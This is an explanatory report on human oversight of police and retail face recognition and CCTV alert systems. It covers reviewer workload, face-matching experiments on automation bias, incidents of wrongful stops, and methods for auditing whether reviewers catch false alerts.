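| 30 alerts an hour, one reviewer who needs only 45 seconds for each | 38% | 27 seconds | 38 metres |
| 30 alerts an hour, two reviewers | 38% | 15 seconds | 21 metres |

Six more alerts an hour triple the wait for review. At 40 or more alerts an hour, one reviewer can't keep up, and the queue grows until the alerts slow down or someone switches off a camera.

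### Staff, cameras or expiry

Adding a reviewer shortens the wait most. The two reviewers are each idle for more than half their shift, but this idle time is useful because it means somebody is free when an alert arrives. The benefit disappears if both have to judge every alert, as under the EU's two-person rule, because each then receives all 30. A deployer who wants two separate judgements and a short wait needs about four reviewers.

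A deployer that cannot afford more staff can reduce alerts by using fewer cameras or a shorter watchlist. Halving the number of alerts cuts the average wait from 270 seconds to 54. Using fewer cameras also means scanning fewer people. Immigration Enforcement warns its staff that an overly large watchlist may require a prohibitive number of people to respond to alerts.

Reviewers make more mistakes under time pressure, so halving the review time makes sense only if a better screen or better pictures make the comparison easier.

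Officers on the ground can become a bottleneck too. If a conversation with a passer-by takes ten minutes, a pair of officers can manage at most six an hour, however quickly the reviewer works.

Another option is to let old alerts expire. An alert that is several minutes old can be harmful, because officers looking for a man in a green coat may find the wrong man. Suppose an alert disappears if nobody has started to review it within 60 seconds. With 30 alerts an hour and one reviewer, the model predicts that about 30% will expire. If true alerts expire as often as false ones, and the system recognises 90% of wanted people, the reviewer will see alerts for only 63% of them.

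An expired alert is an acceptable failure if officers never approach someone because of it, since it may then hinder the search but does not harm an innocent passer-by. The log should count expired alerts separately. Otherwise, the force could truthfully report a recognition rate of 90% even though its staff never looked at almost a third of the matches. If many alerts expire, the commander should switch off some cameras, because scanning people's faces when nobody has time to check the results intrudes on them for very little benefit.

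### Behaviour alerts at Willesden Green

The police face recognition deployments described here produced few alerts, so their reviewers rarely faced a queue. Behaviour detection can produce far more. From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) tested software on existing CCTV at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, to detect falls, loitering, weapons, fare evasion and much else. The trial produced over 44,000 alerts, or about 120 a day. Reviewing them all at 90 seconds each would have taken three hours a day.

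Staff didn't have to respond to every event. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the designers divided events into real-time alerts and "insights only", which fed statistics. Someone on the track triggered a real-time alert, while fare evasion counted as "insights only".

TfL chose a busy station with few staff because it wanted to help such stations. The customer service supervisors who received the alerts therefore had other work to do, and already had several applications to watch on one desktop screen. Staff at the stations that would gain most from automated detection may also have the least time to check its alerts.

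TfL limited the workload partly by choosing what to detect, and its staff narrowed 77 possible uses to 11. For some events they also set time limits, which work much like a threshold. The software flagged people who loitered in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes, sat on a bench for more than 10 minutes, or stood over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds. A shorter limit would bring help sooner to a passenger in distress but would also flag more people waiting for a friend.

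Supervisors could ask for changes, and those on the night shift wanted all alerts except "person on track" switched off while the station was closed, because they knew who was working there. This spared them many alerts about their own colleagues, but it also meant the system would not flag an intruder elsewhere in the station.

The software also flagged children walking closely behind their parents as possible fare evaders. The headline of City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* wrongly links this to the British Transport Police's face recognition pilot, although the article places the errors in earlier trials at stations including Willesden Green. TfL had asked for software that detected people following someone else through a ticket gate, so the detection may have been correct. A supervisor who looked at the picture would probably have seen at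 once that it showed a parent and child, but with "insights only" nobody was required to look at it.

After six months TfL extended the trial and drew up new requirements for fare evasion. They included unblurring faces, linking incidents that involved the same person, and keeping images of repeat offenders for longer than 14 days. These changed the reviewer's job. A reviewer can fairly easily see that somebody jumped over a gate, but deciding whether the same person did it last week means comparing faces, which takes longer and needs different training.

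### Designing the alert screen

TfL put a large iPad next to the supervisors' desktop monitor and locked it to this application, so that alerts appeared without covering anything else. Supervisors could look at the images, add a comment and choose one of three answers: "valid (action required)", "valid (no action required)" or "invalid".

The middle answer is useful because the software can be right about an event that doesn't matter, such as a member of staff entering a restricted area. With only two buttons, a supervisor would have to record that alert as either an error or useful. For face alerts, a third button could say "can't tell", and officers should treat that answer as a rejection. Without it, an unsure reviewer has to guess, and may feel that confirming the match is safer.

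A face alert should show how many seconds ago the person passed the camera. If several alerts are waiting, the newest should come first, because that person is probably still nearby. The software should combine repeated behaviour alerts about the same event. If a man stays on a bench for half an hour, the supervisor should get one alert to update instead of three to answer separately.

The system in Western Australia pixelates faces on the operator's screen unless they have triggered an alert. This protects other people's privacy and removes a distraction for the reviewer, who can still see the two faces relevant to the alert.

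TfL promised not to use the dashboard to measure or manage staff performance, and not to use the technology in disciplinary procedures. A supervisor who ignored a pop-up while helping an injured passenger therefore had less reason to click an answer just to clear the screen. TfL could still count unanswered alerts for the station as a whole to learn whether the workload was too high.

The screen must also make it obvious when the system has stopped working. Early in the trial, a processor failed and some alerts never reached the dashboard, but the project team did not notice for a few days. A busy supervisor can mistake a broken detector for a quiet shift, so the screen should show when the software last analysed a picture from each camera. A live test is better still, such as the one Immigration Enforcement runs at the start of a deployment, when volunteers on a test watchlist walk past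 the cameras. If no alert appears, staff know that something may be wrong before they rely on the system.

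## How well people catch false alerts

People often fail to notice that two photographs show different strangers, and they do worse when a computer has just labelled the faces a match. In the main experiments, they wrongly accepted between one in seven and one in two of these mismatched pairs. Records from real deployments are much scarcer. The most detailed, from London in 2018 and 2019, suggests that staff caught at most about half of the false alerts.

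### Comparing two strangers

Reviewers usually know neither the passer-by nor the person on the watchlist, so their job is harder than picking out a friend in a blurry photograph, which almost anyone can do. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) gives the usual error rate for comparing two faces as 10% to 20% in ideal conditions, even among professionals.

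*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment closest to an officer's check in the street. Passport officers compared identity photographs with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On other face-matching tests, they did no better than students or the general public.

A year later, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the output of such software. Participants saw a passport photograph next to eight similar faces that the software had picked from a database of more than a million. They had 18 seconds to pick out the same person or answer that nobody matched. Half of the sets of eight included an older picture of the person.

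The 48 untrained participants were right 47.6% of the time. The 24 passport staff, who used this software in their daily work, were right 48.1% of the time. Only the seven specialist examiners did clearly better, at 69.1%.

Reviewers of live alerts should do better than this, because they usually judge one candidate rather than eight. But participants also made many mistakes when nobody on the list matched. White and colleagues think this is because software searching a huge database finds very convincing lookalikes. A long watchlist should have a similar effect. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that newer algorithms return more plausible wrong matches, so better software may give reviewers fewer false alerts but make each one harder to spot.

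Practice alone doesn't seem to help. In the 2015 experiment, passport staff with more years in the job were no more accurate. Papesh tested more than 800 notaries, who routinely check identity documents, and found that the task remains difficult for them too (*Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, 2018).

However, individuals differ widely. The passport staff's scores in 2015 ranged from 20% to 85%. The specialist examiners overlooked the right person as often as the others did, but they chose the wrong person less often. Avoiding wrong matches is the skill a reviewer needs to prevent wrongful stops. But the experiment included only seven examiners and couldn't separate talent from training. White and colleagues also cite research in which examiners' advantage was clearest when they had longer to look, so they may lose some of it in a ten-second review.

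These results support choosing reviewers by testing them, but they don't justify trusting someone just because they are called a "super-recogniser". *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to identify such people and don't know exactly how much better than average they are.

### After the software has given its answer

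In a live system, the reviewer sees only pairs of faces that the software has already matched. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much a prior verdict affects people's judgments. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw the label "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. The labels were unrelated to the truth, because each pair had one label in half of the labeled booklets and the opposite label in the rest.

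After leaving out 33 volunteers who had misjudged two easy pairs of celebrities, they found these rates:

| Label next to the faces | Mismatched pairs wrongly accepted | Matching pairs correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

A face alert is in effect a "same person" label, so the last row is closest to a reviewer's situation. The gap between 17% and 25% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 19% and 25% is less certain because the margins of error overlap slightly.

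Volunteers might have looked less carefully at the faces once they had a label to rely on. Howard and colleagues tested this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give a particular answer. If H is the share of matching pairs a person accepts and F is the share of mismatched pairs they accept, then:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

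criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Higher sensitivity means the person is better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. A lower criterion means the person needs less resemblance between the faces to answer "same".

With the "same person" label, the volunteers' sensitivity was 1.24 and their criterion was 0.05. With the "different people" label, sensitivity was 1.38 and the criterion was 0.27. The difference in sensitivity could easily be chance, but the difference in the criterion is unlikely to be. The volunteers apparently examined the faces about equally well with either label, but needed less resemblance to declare a match when the label said "same person". If reviewers at an alert screen are affected in the same way, telling them to concentrate won't solve the problem.

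The labels had almost exactly the same effect whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person. The second reviewer at British ports sees only matches that a police officer has already confirmed, and may therefore be more likely to answer "same" because of the officer's decision as well as the software's result.

Volunteers in that experiment had no time limit. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They first judged alone whether the faces matched. They then saw the answer of a simulated system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own.

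The verdict raised their average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own. On pairs the system got wrong, the verdict reduced their accuracy by 31% from its starting level if they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45% if they had seen them for two or five. But the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment can't establish that time pressure made people accept more of them.

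These results also weaken the case for having reviewers form their own view before they see the system's answer. The participants did this, and many still gave up a correct answer. They switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of cases where they had been guessing, compared with 7% where they had felt certain. But they could no longer see the faces when they were shown the system's answer, whereas a reviewer at an alert screen can usually look again.

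Poor images may make reviewers rely more on the software. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people followed the algorithm more when masks covered part of the faces. A scarf or a bad camera angle could plausibly have the same effect, and the software is also more likely to be wrong in those conditions.

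People also fail to correct biased software. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system about as often as a fair one. A hiring decision may have no single right answer, unlike a comparison of two faces. But reviewers of face alerts have a similar difficulty, because they can't recognise a bias from any single alert.

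### When false alerts are rare

Most experiments use equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) also tested rarer mismatches in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only 10% were.

A reviewer using good software sees false alerts even less often than that. In London in 2024–25, one in every 208 alerts was false. In the Western Australian trial, the rate was one in 32, or about one false alert for every 11 deployments, so a reviewer there might have worked for weeks without seeing one.

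Other experiments have found that people catch mismatches equally well whether these make up 2% or 50% of pairs, so reviewers in London don't necessarily miss even more than half. The effect of how common mismatches are seems to depend on the task, and it isn't clear which result applies better to an alert screen.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested people's judgments with a real face recognition system when mismatches were rare. They showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched. Participants judged each pair first without help and then again with the system's answer. One group saw a similarity score, while the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system got every pair right, and participants knew that it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests.

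Both groups became more accurate by about the same amount, though nobody in either group got every pair right. But the group that saw only verdicts became more willing to answer "match". This shift happened within the first 40 pairs and affected the answers they gave before seeing the computer's. Repeatedly seeing "match" had apparently changed what they expected. People who saw the scores shifted less because they were more cautious about pairs close to the threshold.

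The score can also mislead people. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants looked for a criminal among three candidates, each with a score supposedly produced by the software. The scores were random, but participants thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal. Although none of the candidates was the criminal, 74% of participants picked one.

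The two experiments are compatible. People can use a real score to judge how likely the software is to be wrong, but they will also trust a meaningless number. Before showing reviewers the score, a deployer should therefore check that low-scoring alerts are false more often. Reviewers should then use the score mainly as a reason to look again when it is barely above the threshold.

### Why a less accurate reviewer can still help

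*Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which people received advice from a highly accurate system. The advice made most people more accurate, but the average participant with advice was still far less accurate than the system alone. Participants missed the system's errors and overturned many of its correct answers. Three years later, Hua and colleagues found the same.

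A reviewer can be worth having even when the software alone is more accurate overall, because overall accuracy treats accepting a false alert and rejecting a correct one as equal mistakes. Suppose 97 of 100 alerts are correct, and a reviewer rejects two of the three false alerts but also ten of the correct ones. The reviewer makes 89 right decisions, compared with 97 for the software alone, but officers approach one innocent person instead of three. Depending on the watchlist, that reduction can be worth losing ten correct matches.

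People can also make the combined result more accurate if they judge independently. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes an experiment in which the combined answers of one trained examiner and the best algorithm were right for every pair in the test, which neither had managed alone. Averaging the answers of several people also brought accuracy close to perfect.

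In that experiment, a calculation combined two separate judgements. A person reviewing an alert usually sees the software's judgement before deciding whether to agree. A deployer could imitate the more successful method by asking the reviewer to rate the resemblance from one to six, and passing the alert on only if the rating and the similarity score are high enough when combined. This would need testing on real alerts, since most reviewers aren't trained examiners and all the pairs they see have already passed the threshold.

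### How far the experiments resemble live review

None of these experiments reproduced the conditions of working in a police van on a busy street. Most participants were students or members of the public, and their wrong answers didn't lead to anyone being stopped. Real reviewers know that a mistake affects someone, which may make them more careful. They may also know the camera's weaknesses, and can ask a nearby officer to check the person's height.

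Other differences make the real job harder. The experiment used passport photographs, which are sharper than frames from a street camera. Participants worked through the pairs one after another, without a radio distracting them or pressure from a colleague who wanted an arrest. White and colleagues warn that real performance may be substantially worse than in their experiment, because real searches rarely contain the person being sought.

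The percentages therefore can't predict how a particular force's reviewers will perform. The finding that seeing a prior verdict makes people more likely to agree with it is more dependable, because it has recurred in experiments with different faces, participants and instructions. Hua and colleagues recently found the same effect, although they also tested people without professional experience.

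### What reviewers did in London in 2018 and 2019

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's first trials of live facial recognition from inside the operation. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) traces 42 matches from the software's alert to what happened on the street.

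| What happened | Number of matches |
|---|---|
| The software produced a match | 42 |
| Staff rejected it as not credible | 16 |
| Staff accepted it, but officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and found that the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and found that the match was right | 8 |

Only eight of the 42 matches, or 19%, were definitely correct. Of the people officers stopped, 36% were definitely correct matches. Checking the images therefore helped, and without it officers might have tried to stop 16 more people. But staff accepted 14 matches that turned out to be wrong.

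These figures suggest that staff caught roughly half of the false alerts. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong and the four people lost in the crowd were correct matches, staff caught 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53%. If those four were also false alerts, staff caught 16 of 34, or 47%. The true figure may be lower, because nobody stopped the 16 people to check whether the rejected matches were wrong.

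Most of the matches were false, so the rarity of false matches can't explain these mistakes. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning officers tended to treat a match as grounds for stopping somebody unless there was a clear reason not to. In signal detection terms, their criterion for acting on a match was low. Better pictures would not have fully corrected this, because the problem was partly what officers thought they should do when unsure.

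The Metropolitan Police called the report unbalanced and preferred to count errors as a share of everyone scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. That rate doesn't reflect the decisions staff made after an alert, which Fussey and Murray had criticized.

The software and the force's procedures have changed a great deal since then, so we can't use the 2019 results to judge how often London's reviewers catch false alerts today. Recent figures from elsewhere are hard to interpret. The nine incorrect alerts that police in Western Australia reported may be all the errors the system made, or only the ones that reviewers failed to reject. A force that wants to show that its reviewers catch false alerts has to publish their rejections too.

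### A supermarket trial and the French Olympics law

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, tried facial recognition in 25 shops in 2024 to find people who had stolen from them or threatened staff. Two trained employees had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it. The country's Privacy Commissioner reported in June 2025 that the system had raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208.

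Staff didn't confirm the remaining 534 alerts (31%). Some of these were presumably false alerts that staff caught, but others may have concerned people who left before anyone could check. The total also doesn't show how often the second employee disagreed with the first, so it can't be used to measure what the second check added.

The two-person rule didn't prevent every mistake. In April 2024, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua confronted a shopper, Te Ani Solomon, after mistaking her for a woman the shop had banned. The company blamed human error, which is a poor defence of the system because the human check was meant to catch this kind of mistake.

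France tested software that detects events rather than faces. A 2023 law, passed to prepare for the Paris Olympics, let police and transport operators use it to look for events such as abandoned objects, crowd surges and people entering forbidden areas. A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, evaluated the test. Its report, made public in January 2025, found that the results varied greatly with the type of event and the place.

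The software detected people in forbidden areas fairly well but abandoned objects poorly. At the national railway company, SNCF, it raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects. About 62% were false and only 21 were useful, so staff had to look at about 13 alerts for each useful one. The remaining 80 or so were neither false nor useful, perhaps because the owner was standing nearby.

Reviewers can catch this kind of error more easily than a false face match, because anyone can see that a bench isn't a suitcase. Nor does the error lead to anyone being stopped. But after a dozen useless alerts, staff may dismiss the next one without looking. The French figures cover only the software's performance, so they don't show how often this happened.

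### Three failures at different steps

In February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime community worker, with a wanted man. The reviewer didn't stop the error, and officers approached Thompson. He says that he showed them several identity documents, but that they continued to hold him, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. They let him go after 20 to 30 minutes.

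The most serious failure came after the officers had reason to doubt the match. They could compare Thompson with the watchlist picture, and they had documents with his name on them. The alert had been the only reason to suspect him, and each document weakened that reason. An officer might reasonably ask another question or two, since a wanted man could carry someone else's documents, but these officers seem to have expected Thompson to prove the software wrong. The High Court's 2026 judgment about the force's policy doesn't settle whether they treated him properly.

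In Baltimore County, Maryland, people caught a false gun alert, but police came anyway. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had just put an empty crisp packet in his pocket when Omnilert's software, which looks for guns in the school's camera images, raised an alert.

According to Omnilert, its staff looked at the image and forwarded it to the school district because it closely resembled a gun. The district's security team then reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. But the principal, who had also received the alert, didn't realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police. They arrived with their guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him, but found no gun.

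The reviewer who correctly rejected the alert lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because the rejection didn't stop anyone from acting on the alert. A more accurate reviewer would have made no difference. The district could have sent the alert to the principal only after the security team confirmed it, or required the school's officer to check with that team before calling for help. A school that fears a shooting will not want to wait long, but here the team had already finished its review.

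Reviewing alerts is meant to prevent police from pointing guns at a boy with a crisp packet, and the arrangement as a whole failed to do that. Omnilert said that its system had worked as intended, which is true only in the narrow sense that software flagged an object and people reviewed it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020, but many employees weren't prepared to judge its alerts. A 2023 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that the system produced thousands of false matches and that employees had little or no training in how often alerts could be wrong. In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations.

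Training would have helped with single alerts, but the complaint also describes an error that no shop employee could have recognised. In five days, the system raised over 900 alerts for one watchlist picture in more than 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles. One of these alerts could look plausible to the employee who saw it. Somebody at head office who compared the shops would have known that one person couldn't have visited them all, and could have removed the picture from the watchlist.

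### What the police inspectorate found about recorded images

Searches of recorded images can show whether people check the software's results properly when they have hours or days to do so. In 2026, HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on such searches but did not examine live facial recognition. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries.

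Inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on facial recognition and acted inappropriately as a result, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. More experienced investigators generally understood its limits.

A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that the misunderstanding is fairly common. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of officers wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds couldn't remember any training on facial recognition in the past year. The 779 respondents were only 13% of the eligible users of the national police database, so they may not be typical.

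Big Brother Watch called it alarming that officers treat a match as real evidence rather than a probability score, and said this makes wrongful arrests more likely. It cited the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours. The inspectorate's wording is more cautious. Such failures could be rare, given the small number of cases among more than 300,000 searches a year.

The number of known cases is a minimum, because police forces have not looked very hard for others. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their facial recognition records. LBC reports that two of the 43 forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

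The inspectorate's findings are more relevant to engagement officers than to reviewers at a live alert screen. Some investigators apparently assumed that the trained operator's comparison of the faces was conclusive. An officer in the street who hears over the radio that a match is confirmed could easily assume the same, and would have much less time to check.

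## How to test whether oversight works

To find out how well its reviewers catch false alerts, a police force needs someone to audit its people, records and equipment. The steps below start with the cheapest, because an early failure can make a later step pointless. For example, testing how well a reviewer compares faces is of little use until she has a way to reach the officers in time.

The auditor can be an employee of the deployer, a regulator or a hired specialist, but shouldn't report to anyone who commands deployments. In their latest live facial recognition policy, Essex Police (2026) want the review after each deployment to have some independence from the gold commander.

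### Check authority and training

The auditor picks a recent deployment and asks who held each role that day, which document gave them authority, when they were last trained and how they scored on any tests. The auditor then asks each person separately what they are allowed to do. A reviewer should be able to explain how to reject an alert and how to pause the system or reach someone who can.

The deployer passes if the names, documents and answers agree, and if its training ends in a test that people can fail. It could cheat by writing appointment letters after the auditor contacts it, or by offering attendance certificates as proof of competence. The auditor can make both harder by asking for the original files and individual test scores.

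The minutes of the police force's oversight board are also worth reading. Sampson reports in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* that the ICO did not always find facial recognition on such boards' regular agendas. If a board has never discussed false alerts, a reviewer's warnings probably go no further than the commander.

The ICO's audits consisted largely of this kind of inspection. Between June 2025 and March 2026, it audited six police forces in England and Wales with their consent, though it counts South Wales and Gwent, which it audited together, as one. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

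In August 2026 the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* summarised the results. The ICO had made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. It called for urgent attention to senior oversight, training, staff's understanding of their roles, and checks on accuracy and bias.

The summary includes no figure for how often reviewers confirm false alerts. Computer Weekly reports that the ICO noted "human oversight from trained staff" at South Wales and Gwent, but trained staff can still miss errors. The auditors had no current live deployments to watch at two other forces, because Leicestershire wasn't using live facial recognition and Essex had already paused it, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

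The ICO audits data protection, so it had no particular duty to measure how well people compare faces. But a force shouldn't present a good rating as proof that its staff compare faces well. Biometric Update reports that London's Metropolitan Police later received a "reasonable" rating for live facial recognition, despite the gaps in its training records.

### Trace alerts from the log to the outcome

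An auditor can reconstruct what happened after an alert only if the log contains enough detail.

| What the log should record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Alert number, camera and software version | Whether alerts are missing, and whether errors cluster on one camera or follow an update |
| Time the person passed and time of the alert | How far the person may have walked before anyone looked |
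| Similarity score and threshold | Whether false alerts score just above the threshold, and whether someone changed it |
| Each reviewer's verdict and reason | Whether the second reviewer ever disagrees with the first |
| Time each reviewer opened the alert and answered | How long they looked at the faces |
| Time officers received the alert and approached | Whether they waited for the reviewer's answer |
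| Outcome, and how officers established the person's identity | Whether the verdict was right |

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in its non-binding guide to human oversight that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the reviewer finally took. Without both records, nobody can tell whether the reviewer made any difference.

Testing oversight requires records of individual alerts as well as a summary of the whole deployment. Essex Police's deployment record includes the threshold, statistics, outcomes and a summary of any problems. Operators and engagement officers also fill in logs, so an auditor may have to combine several documents to follow one alert.

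If there are few alerts, the auditor should trace all of them. If there are thousands, a sensible sample would include every rejection, every approach to the wrong person and a random selection of the rest. Essex Police delete the personal data behind an alert within 24 hours, so an auditor who wants to see the faces has to come on the day of the deployment. The auditor should judge each pair of faces before looking at the reviewer's verdict.

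Working backwards from arrests and complaints also helps. Suffolk Constabulary reported four arrests from three operations in August 2026, but two of them were made during a deployment with no facial recognition alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an officer recognising someone, but the force can't credit those arrests to the software.

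The deployer passes this step if staff approached people only after a reviewer had confirmed the alert, and if the recorded reasons match the pictures. Approaching someone before the reviewer has answered is a serious fault, while one missing reason is minor. Staff can cheat by picking days with good records for the sample or by filling in reasons afterwards. The auditor should export the log directly from the system, look for gaps in the alert numbers and be suspicious if 40 entries in a row give the same reason.

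Even a complete log entry may describe a poor check. Thames Valley Police said that officers made their own visual assessment before the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, whom a search of recorded images had wrongly linked to a burglary. An auditor who saw only the entry "visual assessment completed" would have had no reason to object.

### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of alerts that reviewers reject, is easy to calculate from a log. Suppose a system raises 200 alerts and eight are false. A perfect reviewer would have an override rate of 4% and a reviewer who approves everything would have a rate of 0%, because their decisions differ on only eight alerts.

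Suppose eight of 200 alerts are false. A reviewer who rejects eight alerts at random has the same 4% override rate as one who rejects exactly the false ones, but has about a 72% chance of missing all eight. Reviewers can therefore easily game an override target by rejecting a few alerts each week.

Knowing which alerts were false would help the auditor, but eight false alerts are still too few to measure a reviewer's skill. If she catches six of them, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 97%. The auditor often won't know which alerts were false, because officers don't stop people whose alerts the reviewer has rejected.

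Better software makes the override rate even less useful. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports the Metropolitan Police's claim that their cameras in Croydon scanned almost half a million faces and produced one false alert. If that figure includes every false alert, the reviewers had only one chance during the pilot to correctly reject an alert.

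Auditors can still use variation in the override rate to decide where to look. If one reviewer rejects far fewer alerts than colleagues on the same cameras, or rejections stop after a new sergeant arrives, auditors should find out why.

### Watch a live shift

An observer can spot problems that the log doesn't record, such as a reviewer answering the radio while checking a match, a colleague leaning over and saying "that's him", or officers starting to walk before they have an answer. The observer should time each step independently and compare these times with the log afterwards.

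During a good shift, the reviewer looks at both pictures, officers wait, and someone notices when the queue grows or the light changes. The observer should also ask to see the silver commander's reviews. In Essex, the commander must record these at suitable intervals during the deployment and include some analysis of the software's performance.

People work more carefully when someone is watching them. The simplest way to check for this is to compare review times during an auditor's visit with those from the previous month. If reviewers take 12 seconds in front of the auditor and three seconds otherwise, the three-second figure better reflects how they usually work. Unannounced visits also help, though an outside auditor may need the police's permission to enter the van where reviewers work.

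Observation can't measure how many errors reviewers catch, because an observer could attend several deployments without seeing a single false alert.

### Run seeded tests

In a seeded test, the auditor gives reviewers alerts with known answers and counts their mistakes. The alerts must include non-matches, meaning pairs that show two different people, because only these reveal how often reviewers confirm false alerts.

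The number of non-matches matters a great deal. Suppose a team judges 60 and confirms none. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a team that wrongly confirms 5% of non-matches has a chance of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, of getting all 60 right. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper limit, the highest error rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result. After *n* non-matches without an error, it is

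upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

or roughly 3 divided by *n*. For 60 non-matches this gives about 5%. To bring it down to 1%, the team needs about 300 without an error. The table also includes results with a few mistakes.

| Non-matches wrongly confirmed | Upper limit after 60 | Upper limit after 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

These limits assume that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. If ten reviewers all judge the same 30 pairs, the auditor has 300 answers but has learned about only 30 pairs. Giving each reviewer different pairs avoids this, but it measures the team's average, which can hide one poor reviewer among nine good ones. For a single reviewer who gets all 30 non-matches right, the upper limit on the error rate for non-matches is still about 10%.

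The share of non-matching pairs also affects the result. In some of the experiments described earlier, people missed more non-matches when these were rare, so a test in which half the pairs are non-matches may make reviewers look better than they are. But using a realistic rate takes too long. If 4% of alerts are false, a test with 300 non-matches needs 7,500 alerts, or about 31 hours of work at 15 seconds each. One non-match in ten seems a reasonable compromise, since the test then needs 3,000 alerts, which ten reviewers could finish in 75 minutes each.

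The non-matches must also be hard. Pictures of two random strangers are too easy, because the software would rarely flag them. Pairs that the deployer's own software has scored above the threshold are better, and some pairs should be relatives. Biometric Update reports that the Metropolitan Police's software wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson by matching him with a picture of his brother.

No law sets a pass mark, but a deployer can work one out from the number of people it would wrongly approach. At a station with 50 false alerts a day, reviewers who confirm 5% of them would send officers to two or three innocent people every day. With one false alert a day, the same reviewers would do so about once every 20 days. The test should also set a minimum score on true matches, so that reviewers cannot pass by rejecting every alert.

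A deployer could cheat by leaking the answers, putting its best people on shift for the test, or repeating the test until the team passes. The auditor should therefore hold the test pictures itself, test whoever is on the ordinary rota, and report every attempt.

### Test without stopping a stranger

AESIA's guide describes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the deployer can check whether people notice. In the guide's medical example, the software proposes the wrong dose of insulin, and the doctor has to spot the mistake and enter the right dose.

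AESIA wants this mode available only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in a working system could cause a real one. For example, if a reviewer confirmed a face alert planted as a false match during a deployment, officers might stop an innocent passer-by.

The safest method is to replay recorded footage of volunteers on the reviewers' usual screen, in their usual room, with the radio on but no connection to officers in the street. This can reproduce most of the conditions of a shift, but reviewers know their answers won't affect anyone. They may be more relaxed as a result, or more careful because they know someone is marking them.

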